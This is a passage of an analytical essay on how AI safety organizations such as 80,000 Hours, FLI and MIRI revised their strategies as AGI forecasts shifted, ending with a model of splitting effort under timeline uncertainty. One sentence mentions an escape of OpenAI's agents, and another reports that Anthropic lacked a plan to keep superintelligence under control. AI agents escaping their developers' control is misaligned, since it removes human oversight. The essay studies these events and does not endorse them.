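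One commenter asked 80,000 Hours to promise to return to its broader mission under specific conditions, such as AI investment falling below a stated amount or models failing a named test by 2030. 80,000 Hours had said it planned to identify signs that the strategy was going wrong, but it named none in the announcement. It also said it would need a fairly strong reason to change course.

### The forecast moves

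In January 2026, 80,000 Hours changed "AGI by 2030" to "within the next decade" in the version of *We're shifting our strategic approach to focus more on AGI* (2025) on its own website. According to a note added to the article, staff now think AGI is more likely to arrive between 2030 and 2035 than by 2030, but they don't give either period a probability above 50%.

80,000 Hours kept the strategy, which is defensible because AGI in 2033 would still be a good reason to concentrate on it in 2026. But the commenter's request was sensible, because the date in the original argument moved within about a year and nobody outside the organization could tell how much further it would have to move before 80,000 Hours reconsidered.

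The change could matter more for the people 80,000 Hours advises. A five-year doctorate started in 2026 will end in 2031, which is too late if AGI comes by 2030 but might leave a few years for useful work if AGI comes in 2034. By November the AI Futures Project's forecasts had moved sharply earlier again, so a student who chose a doctorate because of the longer estimate had reason to doubt that choice before the first term ended.

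## How the Future of Life Institute turned from experts to the public

80,000 Hours gave up part of its general audience to concentrate on AI, whereas FLI sought a broader audience. In its early years, FLI tried to win over AI researchers, often in private, but since 2023 it has focused on persuading the public.

### Winning over researchers

FLI kept journalists out of its Puerto Rico conference in January 2015 and barred anyone from sharing a participant's remarks without permission. These rules were meant to encourage "candid and constructive discussions", according to FLI's *AI safety conference in Puerto Rico* (2015). An open letter followed on 11 January. Its first signatories included more than 70 AI scientists and safety researchers, according to *Open Letter for Robust AI Research* (2015) from CSER, a Cambridge centre that studies existential risk. More than 11,000 people eventually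 signed.

The Future of Life Institute's letter, *Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence* (2015), recommended only research on making AI beneficial as well as more capable, because "our AI systems must do what we want them to do". It didn't mention extinction or superintelligence, so almost any AI researcher could agree with it. DeepMind's three founders signed it, as did Ilya Sutskever, Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and Yann LeCun, who ran Facebook's AI laboratory. Bostrom and Yudkowsky also signed.

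*New International Grants Program Jump-Starts Research to Ensure AI Remains Beneficial* (Kumar, 2015) reports that this agreement persuaded Elon Musk to pay for FLI's grants. In July 2015 FLI chose 37 teams to share about $7 million, of which Open Philanthropy contributed $1,186,000. One grant went to MIRI for work on superintelligent systems. Others went to the president and a past president of the main association of AI researchers, for work on systems that notice when they are failing and systems that explain their decisions. The grants therefore gave well-known researchers a reason to work on safety without accepting MIRI's view of it.

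In January 2017 the Future of Life Institute (FLI) brought more than 100 people to Asilomar, in California, to agree on principles for AI. FLI started with a long list of existing opinions, revised it after surveying the participants, and had small groups discuss it. Everyone then voted on each version of each principle. According to FLI's *A Principled AI Discussion in Asilomar* (2017), it kept the 23 principles that at least 90% supported. *Asilomar Conference on Beneficial AI* reports that 1,797 AI and robotics researchers and 3,923 other people eventually signed them.

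The 90% rule kept the principles mild. Participants agreed only to avoid "strong assumptions regarding upper limits" on how capable AI might become. Dan Weld, a computer scientist at the University of Washington, signed the principles but was bothered by even this wording, which he thought implied that superhuman AI was coming very soon. The organizers said only that a major change was coming "over unknown timescales" (Future of Life Institute newsletter, 2017).

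### Why FLI avoided publicity

Max Tegmark, FLI's president, thought press coverage was harming the subject. In Edge's *What Do You Think About Machines That Think?* (2015), he complained that ill-informed opinions were nearly drowning out calls for a "sober research agenda". The first problem he listed was scaremongering, and he wrote that many journalists seemed unable to write about AI without a picture of an armed robot.

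FLI also thought the coverage made researchers look more divided than they were. In *Russell, Horvitz, and Tegmark on Science Friday*, Galef (2015) wrote that people who read only certain articles might think the leading experts disagreed about whether AI safety was worth studying. Eric Horvitz, Microsoft's head of research, said on the programme that reports of such disagreement were overblown.

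These statements show that FLI feared polarization. It may also have feared alienating researchers, which would explain the closed doors and the mild wording. That fear would have been reasonable, because the subject wasn't yet respectable. In early 2017 MIRI noted that JASON, a group of scientists who advise the US government, had called claims of an existential threat from AI "at best uninformed".

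### The pause letter

On 22 March 2023, eight days after OpenAI released GPT-4, FLI published a very different letter. In it, FLI asked all AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months, and said that if they refused, governments "should step in and institute a moratorium". Fortune (2023) noted that FLI wanted a verifiable pause but didn't explain how to verify it.

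FLI's staff wrote the letter after consulting Bengio, Stuart Russell and others. In *FAQs about FLI's Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023), the staff suggested using the amount of computation in a training run to decide which systems were more powerful than GPT-4. They admitted that the rules they wanted would take longer than six months to arrange. They now assumed AGI was possible "and sooner than many expected", a clear change from the "unknown timescales" of 2017.

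Someone shared the letter on social media before FLI was ready, and people maliciously added false signatures. Even so, more than 30,000 people had signed by September. Musk signed it, though he also founded xAI that year.

The laboratories didn't pause. According to Gizmodo (2023), OpenAI kept working on newer, more capable models over the next six months, while Meta and Amazon shifted resources into AI. Anthony Aguirre, an FLI co-founder who helped draft the letter, wrote a year later in *The Pause Letter* (2024) that the companies had, if anything, sped up. Tegmark told The Guardian (2023) that he had never expected the letter to stop them, because they were in a "race to the bottom".

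If Tegmark didn't expect a pause, the letter's main purpose must have been to change what people were willing to discuss. That is a sensible aim, but it makes the letter's success much harder to judge.

In May 2023 the Center for AI Safety, a San Francisco non-profit, published a one-sentence statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI "should be a global priority", like reducing the risks from pandemics and nuclear war. The center's *Statement on AI Risk* explains that the aim was to make it widely known how many experts took the danger seriously. The heads of the leading AI companies could sign it because signing didn't commit them to anything, whereas FLI had asked them to give up six months of work.

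### The superintelligence statement

Bloomberg's *Prince Harry, Geoffrey Hinton Call for AI Superintelligence Ban* (2025) reported on 22 October that FLI's next big campaign was for a ban on developing superintelligence, with no fixed end date. Governments would lift the ban only after there was "broad scientific consensus" that developers could build superintelligence safely and controllably, and "strong public buy-in".

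FLI had kept the press out of its first conference, but ten years later it wanted the public to have a veto, so it chose signatories from outside AI research as well as within it. *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition* (Hardin, 2026) lists Bengio and Hinton alongside the right-wing broadcasters Steve Bannon and Glenn Beck, Barack Obama's national security adviser Susan Rice, evangelical leaders, and Prince Harry. The statement eventually had about 134,000 signatures, roughly four times as many as the pause letter.

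Russell, who signed the statement, said it wasn't a ban in the usual sense, only a demand for adequate safety measures. But it was less precise than the pause letter, which had at least named a model that companies could compare theirs with. The one-sentence statement didn't specify who would decide that scientists had reached a consensus, or how anyone would measure public support.

In February 2026 FLI started Protect What's Human, a multimillion-dollar national campaign for AI safety rules. The next month Florida's governor, Ron DeSantis, told state agencies to work with FLI to protect families from dangerous AI companion apps.

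### What the public thought

Many Americans were worried about AI before any of these campaigns. AI Impacts' *The public supports regulating AI for safety* describes a Monmouth survey from early 2023, before the pause letter, in which 55% said AI could eventually threaten humanity's existence, up from 44% in 2015.

Shortly before it released the superintelligence statement, FLI ran its own poll of 2,000 American adults, who were first given short descriptions of the terms. According to its report, *The U.S. Public Wants Regulation (or Prohibition) of Expert‑Level and Superhuman AI* (2025), 64% said that superhuman AI should wait until it was proven safe and controllable, or should never be developed. Only 5% wanted it as quickly as possible. Tegmark summarized this as "95% of Americans don't want a race to superintelligence", which overstates the result because the 95% includes everyone who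 gave any other answer.

The way pollsters ask about a ban strongly affects the answers they get. AI Policy Institute's *The AI Safety Majority* (2026) reports a June 2026 survey in which 1,007 likely voters from opt-in online panels had to choose between pairs of policies.

| Choice | First option | Second option |
|---|---|---|
| Mandatory safety standards, or no regulation | 78% | 8% |
| Mandatory safety standards, or a ban on more powerful systems | 66% | 21% |
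| A temporary ban, or no regulation | 63% | 17% |

In the same survey, 82% agreed that companies shouldn't build smarter-than-human AI until they can show that people can control it, which sounds close to FLI's statement. But when voters could choose mandatory standards instead, only about a fifth chose a ban. Advocates of a ban and of ordinary regulation could both truthfully claim majority support.

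In an AP-NORC poll published in October 2026, 64% of American adults said AI was developing too fast, 27% said the pace was about right, and 8% said it was too slow (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026, *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast*).

None of this shows the campaigns changed anyone's mind. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (2025) found little strong evidence that well-publicized warnings had made the public more interested in regulating AI. It also argued that talking about extinction may be a poor way to mobilize people.

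### What governments did

In the year after the pause letter, the White House obtained voluntary safety commitments from AI companies, and President Biden signed an order requiring developers to share safety test results with the government. Britain held the first global summit on AI safety, where 28 countries promised to cooperate. The European Parliament passed the AI Act.

FLI presented much of this as progress since its letter, but the letter wasn't necessarily the cause. The European Commission had proposed the AI Act in 2021. ChatGPT and GPT-4 had just shown politicians what AI could do, and would have prompted hearings and summits without the letter. Axios' *The great AI "pause" that wasn't* (2023) credited FLI more modestly with helping to make it normal to express deep fears about AI. That is plausible, though the extinction statement probably helped too.

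The superintelligence statement has had less visible effect on governments. Senator Bernie Sanders has since proposed a ban on superintelligence, and FLI welcomed calls by world leaders at the United Nations in September 2026 to rein in the race to build it. But President Trump opposes slowing AI down because he thinks China would gain an advantage.

### The employees' statement and Coxon's resignation

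On 28 July 2026, employees of leading AI companies published *Pacing the Frontier*. Two non-profits other than FLI helped organize it, according to The Decoder. The employees asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools "needed to deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development", but they didn't yet ask anyone to slow down. A policy expert who had talked to many of the signatories said they didn't want a pause (Nolan, 2026, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*).

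The statement had 1,224 signatures within about a day, and OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed it. Mowshowitz's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace* gives an early count of 546 signatories at Anthropic, 350 at OpenAI and 199 at Google, or roughly 10%, 3% and 2% of their staff. These shares are small, but the signatories included Dario Amodei and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta. Nearly a quarter of the first 1,134 signed anonymously, according to *Pacing the Frontier* (akrolsmir, 2026).

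Nate Soares of MIRI thought the employees were "softpedaling". He objected to their opening remark that a good outcome "is not guaranteed", arguing that engineers who thought a bridge had even a small chance of killing everyone wouldn't describe it that way. Mowshowitz agreed that the statement was too soft but thought a blunter one would have attracted fewer signatures. FLI had faced the same choice between bluntness and more signatures in 2015.

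When Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic on 8 September, he accused the AI companies of "gambling with our lives" in a post that drew more than 110 million views, according to Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment*. Evan Hubinger, who had worked at MIRI and now led alignment science at Anthropic, replied that Coxon was correct. Hubinger put the chance of human extinction within ten years at more than 10% and said that Anthropic did not yet have a plan for keeping superintelligence under control.

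Sanders arranged a briefing for senators the following week. In a letter dated 4 September on the website of the New York State Assembly (2026), the lawmakers behind three state AI safety laws had already called on the companies to agree on a way to pace development immediately. Coxon's resignation can't have prompted that letter, but the escape of OpenAI's agents may have.

### Hype and distraction

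Critics of the pause letter said its signatories were exaggerating what language models could do. Reid Hoffman, a co-founder of the AI developer Inflection, told Axios that the signatories were "virtue signaling" and had lost credibility with the developers they needed to persuade. In 2026 critics made a similar charge against Hubinger. His post appeared weeks before Anthropic was due to sell shares to the public, and some thought it was marketing.

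That explanation doesn't fit Coxon. Mills (2026) reports in *Scoop* that he gave up his equity when he left. O'Callahan (2026) wrote in *Thoughts on 'Pacing The Frontier'* that everyone he knew who had signed the employees' statement was sincere. Sincere people can be wrong, but the signatories of 2023 were mostly right about how quickly AI would improve. They seem to have been less accurate about the danger of the next few models. Companies have released many systems more powerful than GPT-4, and the worst outcomes so far have been far short of the catastrophe feared in the letter.

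The charge of distraction goes back at least to Asilomar, where Weld said he was much more worried about job losses, and about terrorists using AI, than about an AI deciding to kill people. When the charge came up later, FLI pointed to its support for rules on current harms, including the EU's AI Act. In October 2023 it also joined the campaign group Encode Justice in proposing three American policies to address both present and future harms.

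Safety advocates worried about the opposite, that everyday concerns would push extinction off the agenda. Transformer's *The AI safety movement needs normies* argues that concerns about jobs and surveillance are more likely to get people interested in the larger risks. The AP-NORC poll offers some support for this. About eight in ten adults said it was very or extremely important for the government to keep AI under human control, and about as many said the same of protecting workers. The public seems to want both, but legislators have limited time and may have to choose between them.

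### Whether FLI should have started earlier

The fears behind FLI's early caution haven't come true so far. In the AI Policy Institute's survey, Democrats and Republicans were only two to six points apart on the main safety questions. Some developers resented the pause letter, but three years later more than a thousand of their colleagues signed a statement of their own. FLI may still have been right to be cautious in 2015, when there was much less to show people and many researchers thought the subject was absurd.

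FLI's early work also helped its later campaigns. Hinton, Bengio, Russell and Steve Wozniak signed both the 2015 letter and the 2025 statement. Anca Dragan, who signed the Asilomar principles as an assistant professor at Berkeley, signed the employees' statement as Google DeepMind's head of AI safety. But persuading researchers that safety mattered didn't stop them from racing to develop AI. Sutskever and Musk signed the 2015 letter and co-founded OpenAI that December.

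FLI's delay in turning to the public is harder to defend for the years between GPT-3 and ChatGPT, when it already had researchers' support and could have pointed to a real system. In *Why was the AI Alignment community so unprepared for this moment?*, one participant describes switching from technical work to outreach in 2022, before ChatGPT came out. Language models were close to a test score at which he expected Google to see AI as a threat to its search engine, and well-connected people at a party had seemed much more anxious about AI. A public campaign that began then would have drawn attention less easily, but it would have reached politicians before the companies had chatbots to sell.

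## Which assumptions failed, and how long each change took

FLI took its case to the public about four months after ChatGPT came out. MIRI took three years to announce a new strategy after admitting that its main research programme had failed. The table lists each delay, from the event that exposed a wrong assumption to the public announcement of a change.

Many of the organizations never said which event changed their minds. Where ChatGPT's release is only the most likely trigger, the table marks it "assumed", and the time between the release and the change in strategy is a rough guess.

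| Organization | Assumption that failed | Signal | Signal date | Decision | Announcement | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MIRI | Technique: it could find an alternative to gradient descent | Its own research "largely failed" | December 2020 | 2023 | January 2024 | 3 years |
| OpenAI's safety team | Technique: agents that learn in games and simulations | GPT-2 | February 2019 | Unknown | September 2019 | 7 months |
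| DeepMind's safety team | Technique: agents that learn in games | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown | 2025 or earlier | Unknown |
| Anthropic | Audience: governments would turn company policies into rules | Governments didn't | Unknown | Unknown | February 2026 | Unknown |
| CHAI | Technique: developers would adopt a new design | ChatGPT (assumed) | November 2022 | Unknown | September 2023 | 10 months |
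| FHI | None of the four: Oxford would let it grow | Hiring freeze | 2020 | Late 2023 | April 2024 | Over 3 years |
| Open Philanthropy | Date: there was time to build a field slowly | Cotra's shorter forecast | 2022 | Early 2025 | Early 2025 | Over 2 years |
| 80,000 Hours | Date: AGI was far enough off to keep advising on many causes | ChatGPT (assumed) | November 2022 | Unknown | 2025 | Over 2 years |
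| FLI | Audience: experts were the people to persuade | ChatGPT (assumed) | November 2022 | Unknown | March 2023 | 4 months |

The dates in CHAI's row refer to Stuart Russell's proposal for red lines, because CHAI's research on assistance games continued. The faculty, not the institute, made the decision in FHI's row.

How long MIRI took to change strategy depends heavily on the starting point. It gave up its old programme fairly quickly, about a year after first reporting disappointing results, and then spent two years looking for something better. According to *MIRI 2024 Mission and Strategy Update*, the good reception of Yudkowsky's podcast interview and *TIME* article in early 2023 strongly influenced MIRI's eventual choice. Measured from then, the change took less than a year.

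### What prompted action fastest

The signals were of four kinds: capability results elsewhere, disappointing results of an organization's own, unexpected public reactions, and departures of staff.

Organizations acted fastest when people left. OpenAI disbanded its Superalignment team within days of losing both of the team's leaders, although it had begun moving the work elsewhere some weeks before. When DeepMind offered Allan Dafoe a job, GovAI had to decide whether to stay at Oxford. These events changed who did the work and where, but neither organization dropped an assumption about AI because of them.

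An unexpected public reaction changed MIRI's strategy within the year. That is the only clear case of its kind, so it isn't enough to conclude that public reactions generally change strategies quickly.

Capability results had much less consistent effects. OpenAI's safety team published its first work on language models seven months after GPT-2, and MIRI revised its outlook 13 months after AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol. Open Philanthropy and 80,000 Hours took more than two years to respond to much stronger evidence, probably because they had more to change. OpenAI's team already had a method that worked on text, and FLI only had to write a letter. Open Philanthropy needed organizations to fund and staff to assess them, and 80,000 Hours had built its audience on general advice.

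Organizations took longest to form a new plan when they were responding to their own disappointing results. MIRI's results gave it a good reason to stop what it was doing but did not show what it should do instead.

### The fire alarm argument

All these organizations had to act on disputed evidence. In October 2017, Yudkowsky argued in *There's No Fire Alarm for Artificial General Intelligence* that the evidence would always be disputed, so nobody should wait for a clear sign that AGI was near.

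He began with a 1968 experiment by the psychologists Bibb Latané and John Darley, in which students filled in questionnaires while smoke entered the room. Students on their own responded 75% of the time. Five of the eight groups of three students did nothing, even when the smoke made them cough. A student sitting with two actors who ignored the smoke responded only 10% of the time.

Yudkowsky's explanation is that everyone tries to look calm while checking how others react. When a fire alarm sounds, everyone knows that everyone else has heard it, so nobody looks foolish for leaving. This works even though an alarm is weaker evidence of a fire than smoke under a door, since most alarms are false.

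In his 2017 essay "There's No Fire Alarm for Artificial General Intelligence", Eliezer Yudkowsky thought no event would serve as a fire alarm for AGI because experts would dispute every sign. Even the people closest to a breakthrough often misjudge how near it is, and anyone further from the leading project has less to go on. Wilbur Wright told his brother in 1901 that powered flight was fifty years away, and they flew in 1903. In 1939 Enrico Fermi was 90% confident that a chain reaction in uranium was impossible, and three years later he was running one.

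Prominent researchers usually gave three reasons for thinking AGI was far off: they didn't know how to build it, they found it very hard to get current systems working, and those systems still seemed stupid. Yudkowsky replied that the first two could stay true until shortly before AGI arrived. He argued that work at the frontier always feels hard because companies pay experts to work on what is still difficult. He thought the third would stay true until AGI more or less existed.

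He also doubted that people who confidently said AGI was decades away had any real model of progress. At one conference, a panel of well-known researchers had mostly agreed that AGI was very far away. He asked them for the least impressive thing they were very confident AI couldn't do within two years. After a silence, two of them answered, much more tentatively than before. One named a score of 80% or 90% on Winograd schemas, which test whether a machine can use common sense to work out what a pronoun refers to. The best systems then scored 50% to 60%. Within months one had reached about 70%, so the prediction still held but already looked less safe.

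Yudkowsky suggested that readers examine their own hesitation by imagining that everyone gives AGI a 50% chance of arriving within some number of years and agrees on what to do about it. If they would then feel comfortable acting, he argued, their reluctance comes from fear of looking foolish and has little to do with the date.

Katja Grace, who led the surveys of AI researchers, disagreed with parts of Yudkowsky's argument. Grace (2021) took him to mean that no future development would make it socially acceptable to panic about AGI. Her essay, *Beyond fire alarms*, points out that people took great care over recombinant DNA, the ozone layer and nuclear weapons without any single moment when worrying became acceptable. Alarms can also help gradually, for example by giving cautious people an excuse to leave without admitting fear. Expert surveys can do some of this, and people could deliberately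 build other alarms.

### Whether ChatGPT was a fire alarm

Yudkowsky made two predictions that are easy to confuse, one about evidence and one about permission.

His prediction about evidence has held up. No event has produced agreement that AGI is near. Specialists were divided after GPT-4, according to IEEE Spectrum's *The AI Apocalypse*. Yudkowsky thought it clearly showed AGI was imminent, while the roboticist Rodney Brooks was at the other extreme. In *AI safety*, the computer scientist Aaronson accepted recent models were astonishing but didn't think they should make people much more afraid. They seemed to him very different from the relentlessly optimizing machine that might decide to kill everyone. Even in November 2026, after METR's report, serious forecasters differed by more than ten years.

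Yudkowsky was less accurate about when people would feel free to worry about AI publicly. Within six months of ChatGPT's release, the heads of the leading AI companies had signed a statement about the risk of extinction, and people no longer had to feel embarrassed about discussing it with a senator. ChatGPT also seemed fairly smart in conversation, which Yudkowsky had treated as nearly the same as AGI, but four years later AGI by the usual definitions still hasn't arrived.

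Eliezer Yudkowsky has argued that a fire alarm is only weak evidence of a fire, but makes it clearly acceptable to leave. ChatGPT fits that description fairly well. It settled little about when AGI would come, but anyone could try it, and people knew that many others had.

In April 2022, the forum post *It's time for EA leadership to pull the short-timelines fire alarm* asked leaders in effective altruism to declare that AGI might be close. The writer soon retracted it as "rash and ill-conceived" and apologized, but stood by the probabilities in it. ChatGPT came out seven months after the post. A year after the post, in the discussion of *Metaculus predicts weak AGI in 2 years and AGI in 10*, one participant wondered whether shorter forecasts might serve as the alarm, but rejected the idea because most governments had never heard of Metaculus. Another suggested that politicians would notice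 a new YouGov poll, in which 46% of American adults were at least somewhat concerned that AI might end the human race.

ChatGPT did not have the same effect on everyone.

- Politicians: it probably made the largest difference here. Jamie Bernardi, whom the writer Euan McLean interviewed about the field's mistakes, credited it with the rush of interest in AI policy.
- The public: the effect is less clear, because many Americans were already worried.
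- FLI and MIRI: it gave them a much larger audience, and both changed their plans to use it.
- Safety teams at OpenAI and DeepMind: they had little to learn from it, and OpenAI's team had helped to make it possible.
- AI researchers in general: their forecasts moved sharply earlier in the next survey.
- AI companies: many took it as a reason to go faster, which is not how people should respond to a fire alarm.

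MIRI only partly followed Yudkowsky's recommendation to act without waiting for a sign. It had worked on alignment for years without one, but it waited to prioritize reaching the public until strangers had reacted well, which was the sort of event he had said wouldn't come.

### Scoring the four assumptions

The organizations' plans before 2018 can now be compared on each assumption, though the date of AGI is still open.

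- Date: no organization has yet turned out to be wrong, because none had ruled out a long wait or an early arrival. But Open Philanthropy and 80,000 Hours had both planned for more time than they now expect to have.
- Technique: MIRI and CHAI each hoped for a design that developers didn't adopt. The teams at OpenAI and DeepMind correctly expected learning systems but began with the wrong ones. The other four made no specific bet, so they had less to undo.
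- Builders: Open Philanthropy was right about OpenAI's importance, and OpenAI and DeepMind were right about their own. Nobody planned for Anthropic. MIRI's best case, set out by MIRI (2017), required a project with strong security, trustworthy leadership and a large enough lead to spend a long time on safety. A close race between companies makes that kind of lead unlikely now.
- Audience: the organizations were right that many experts would eventually listen. None planned a large public campaign, and FLI and MIRI later reversed that choice.

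Bernardi thought the field had long dismissed policy partly because many of its members distrusted governments and doubted that countries could coordinate. Holly Elmore, another interviewee, suspected that people had wanted the solution to be technical because they enjoyed technical work. A commenter on the interviews argued in the field's defence that the early researchers were so bad at politics that an earlier campaign might have backfired.

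### Which mistakes cost the most

MIRI lost the most time by being wrong about which technique would work. It spent more than five years on the failed programme and the search for a replacement. Slower AI progress would have made the mistake easier to recover from, but the programme would still have failed.

The timing of the change mattered more for Open Philanthropy. Its technical safety grants rose by $111 million between 2024 and 2025. If it could have found equally good projects a year earlier, its slow start left about that amount of research unfunded in 2024, more than ten times what MIRI spent in its most expensive year. The actual shortfall is probably smaller, since some of the 2025 projects needed better models than researchers had in 2024.

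The harm from choosing the wrong audience is the hardest to estimate. A public campaign could have started after GPT-3, two and a half years before ChatGPT, but even the later campaigns haven't clearly changed policy. An earlier campaign would have mattered a great deal only if it had worked better than the later ones.

Some outside evidence supports giving more weight to assumptions about technique and audience than to assumptions about AGI's date. *Big Picture AI Safety* (McLean, 2024) describes interviews with 17 AI safety experts between March 2023 and February 2024. Its third part, *What mistakes has the AI safety movement made?*, reports that nine of them criticized an overreliance on theoretical arguments, eight thought the field was too insular, six criticized its messaging, and three said it had underestimated the public and policy. Bad forecasts of AGI's date weren't among the main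 themes.

The interviews are suggestive, but they aren't a representative survey. McLean chose interviewees partly for diversity and partly for availability, and he didn't ask everyone about every topic. Nobody from MIRI was available, although several interviewees criticized its work. People may also be less inclined to use the word "mistake" for underestimating the speed of AI progress than for making a bad decision.

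Evan Hubinger defended MIRI in his interview, saying that theory was the best available option when MIRI did its most theoretical work because researchers had no highly capable general-purpose models to experiment on. A commenter replied that some experiments had been possible all along. For example, researchers could have looked for ways to trick Go programs soon after Leela Zero, a strong program that anyone could use, appeared in 2017.

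Universities had a similar opportunity. According to Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity*, less than ten years ago an academic could have trained a language model on a handful of graphics chips. CHAI could therefore have studied small language models before the important ones became too expensive. But few people in 2017 had a strong reason to choose text over games.

The field could again be wrong to expect AGI to resemble the latest breakthrough. Seven of McLean's interviewees expected the first human-level AI to be broadly similar to existing language models, and four expected something quite different. One of them, Daniel Filan, recalled that many people had once expected it to resemble AlphaGo, because that was the exciting breakthrough of the time. He suspected that AGI might differ from language models about as much as language models differ from AlphaGo. Progress since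 those interviews has supported the view of the seven, but the question will remain open until AGI exists.

### Money, leaders, institutions and fashion

Organizations may have changed for reasons that had little to do with what they learned about AI.

Money helped MIRI expand in 2017. Two years earlier, it had discussed running several research programmes once it could afford a larger team. By December 2017 it had raised about $3.16 million for the year, and it planned to hire around ten researchers and engineers and nearly double its budget, to $3.5 million, by 2019. MIRI attributed the expansion to both the donations and its new view of the strategic situation. The money made a second programme possible, but it doesn't explain why MIRI chose such an unusual one.

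Money is a poor explanation for MIRI's turn to the public. MIRI cancelled a fundraiser planned for 2024 because it already had just over two years of reserves. The turn also risked losing its existing donors, who had paid for research. In the wider field, the largest new source of money, the FTX Future Fund, had disappeared just before the change. The cryptocurrency billionaire Sam Bankman-Fried financed many AI safety projects through the fund in 2022, but it dissolved when his exchange went bankrupt that year.

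New leadership doesn't explain much either. MIRI's *April 2024 Newsletter* (2024) notes that Malo Bourgon became chief executive at about the time the strategy changed. But he had already been its chief operating officer, and Yudkowsky's *TIME* article came out seven months before his promotion. FLI changed course under the same president, Max Tegmark. Alexander Berger led Open Philanthropy when it sped up its technical grants, but the public record doesn't show whether Holden Karnofsky would have acted sooner.

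Institutional trouble explains FHI's closure and part of GovAI's departure better than developments in AI do. The boardroom conflict at OpenAI probably also made it easier to break up the Superalignment team.

Fashion is harder to rule out, because the people involved read and trusted each other. In *Field-building and the epistemic culture of AI safety*, Ahmed and colleagues (2024) argue that the field's web forums, career advice, forecasting, research papers and prize competitions hold together a single community with shared values and ways of producing knowledge. A typical member might join a student group, read *Superintelligence*, choose a job on the community's advice, and learn about safety from its forums. *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (2026) highlights two risks that Ahmed and colleagues identified: a heavy reliance on reputation and a tendency for everyone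 to think alike.

Four of McLean's interviewees also thought people in the field were too willing to adopt the views of a few leaders, such as Yudkowsky, Christiano and Bostrom. If so, several organizations shortening their timelines at once is weaker evidence than it seems, because they may all have been listening to the same people.

In *What just happened?*, a researcher who joined DeepMind in 2018 gives a harsher version of this explanation. He argues that alignment researchers gave up on deep scientific understanding because they wanted prestige and the approval of mainstream machine learning. He says they meant to advance safety faster than capabilities but did the reverse, and he thinks many of them made this worse by treating powerful AI as inevitable and then helping to build it.

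One reader's simpler explanation was that capabilities were much easier to advance than alignment, and that drawing attention to AGI was bound to make some people race towards it. If so, it isn't clear that a better strategy was available. The retrospective is a valuable insider's account, but neither side can show what would have happened if safety researchers had stayed away from language models.

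Research did move in the direction he describes, according to publication counts. *Whose Safety?* (2026) classifies 2,182 safety papers from 2020 to 2025. About 35% are on interpretability (the study of what happens inside models), 19% on red-teaming (attacking models to find their weaknesses), and 18% on alignment training. Over those years, the emphasis moved from understanding models to attacking and constraining language models. Nearly 94% of the papers rely on automated measurements, and only about 1% study people. This pattern could mean that researchers were following a fashion, or that they were sensibly studying the systems companies had started to sell.

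The counts also miss much of these organizations' work, because almost all the papers counted appeared at machine learning and language-processing venues, while MIRI and others often published on their own websites and forums. Results also vary with how a study defines the field. *AI Safety for Everyone* (2025), a review of peer-reviewed research, found work on a wide range of risks, much of it unrelated to extinction.

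The organizations responded to ChatGPT in different ways, which is the best evidence that they weren't just following a fashion. MIRI campaigned for a halt to AI development, CHAI kept working on assistance games, FLI sought a broader audience, and 80,000 Hours chose a narrower one. If they had merely copied each other, their plans would probably have been more similar. But they all came to treat AGI as more urgent, and it is much harder to tell how many reached that conclusion independently.

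## Planning when the arrival date is uncertain

Forecasters disagree about when AGI will arrive, but an organization setting next year's budget still has to divide its effort between work that produces results quickly and work that takes years, knowing that its own forecast may be wrong.

### A model of the choice

Suppose an organization puts a share *x* of its effort into fast work, such as testing this year's models or briefing legislators, and the rest into slow work, such as training doctoral students. Let *p* be the probability that AGI comes early, meaning before the slow work produces results.

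| | Value if AGI comes early | Value if AGI comes late |
|---|---|---|
| Fast work | 2√*x* | √*x* |
| Slow work | 0 | 3√(1 − *x*) |

The numbers are only illustrative. Fast work is worth more if AGI comes early, because fewer people will have had time to work on the problem. Slow work can achieve more in total but is useless if AGI arrives first. The square roots stand for diminishing returns, so an organization must do four times as much work to get twice the result.

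On average, the plan is worth

*V* = *p* × 2√*x* + (1 − *p*) × (√*x* + 3√(1 − *x*)) = (1 + *p*)√*x* + 3(1 − *p*)√(1 − *x*).

At the best split, shifting a little more effort to fast work gains exactly as much as it loses:

(1 + *p*) / (2√*x*) = 3(1 − *p*) / (2√(1 − *x*)).

Rearranging and squaring this gives

*x*/(1 − *x*) = [(1 + *p*) / (3(1 − *p*))]².

The best share for fast work is therefore 14% if the chance of early AGI is 10%, 28% if it is 30%, 50% if it is 50%, and 78% if it is 70%. The next table shows how much value the organization loses by choosing the wrong share, as a percentage of what it could have achieved.

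| Share of fast work | *p* = 0.1 | *p* = 0.3 | *p* = 0.5 | *p* = 0.7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 7% | 15% | 29% | 53% |
| 14% | 0% | 1% | 8% | 23% |
| 28% | 1% | 0% | 3% | 14% |
| 50% | 8% | 3% | 0% | 4% |
| 78% | 23% | 14% | 4% | 0% |

An organization that plans for a 10% chance when the real chance is 70% loses about 23%, and one that makes the opposite mistake loses the same amount. Smaller errors cause very little loss. Doing a little fast work avoids most of the loss from doing none. If the chance is 50%, a plan with no fast work loses 29%, while a plan with 14% fast work loses 8%.

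This result depends on diminishing returns. If twice the work always gave twice the result, the best plan would be entirely slow when *p* was below 0.5 and entirely fast when it was above. A hedge can also be too small to have any effect. If a model-testing team needs eight people to be useful, an organization with ten staff can't hedge by assigning one or two of them to testing.

### What the model leaves out

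In the model, the organization chooses its split only once. An organization that could move people instantly could do slow work until AGI was close and then switch, but one that changes slowly needs a larger hedge from the start. Open Philanthropy and 80,000 Hours both took more than two years to respond to new evidence, and a two-year delay uses up half the available time if AGI is four years away.

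The organization may also learn more about *p*. Suppose the real probability is either 10% or 70%, with equal chances, and the organization will find out which before it commits its effort. Choosing the best split in each case would make it about 6% more effective, on average, than using one split for both. Because of diminishing returns, that improvement is worth about 11% of its budget. The information has no value if it arrives after the organization has spent the money.

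The third omission is other people's effort. Suppose ten organizations of equal size would together do best by putting half their effort into fast work, but nine of them put in only 20%. The tenth should then do only fast work, though this raises the combined share to just 28%. The calculation gets harder if the others react, for example by leaving all fast work to the tenth.

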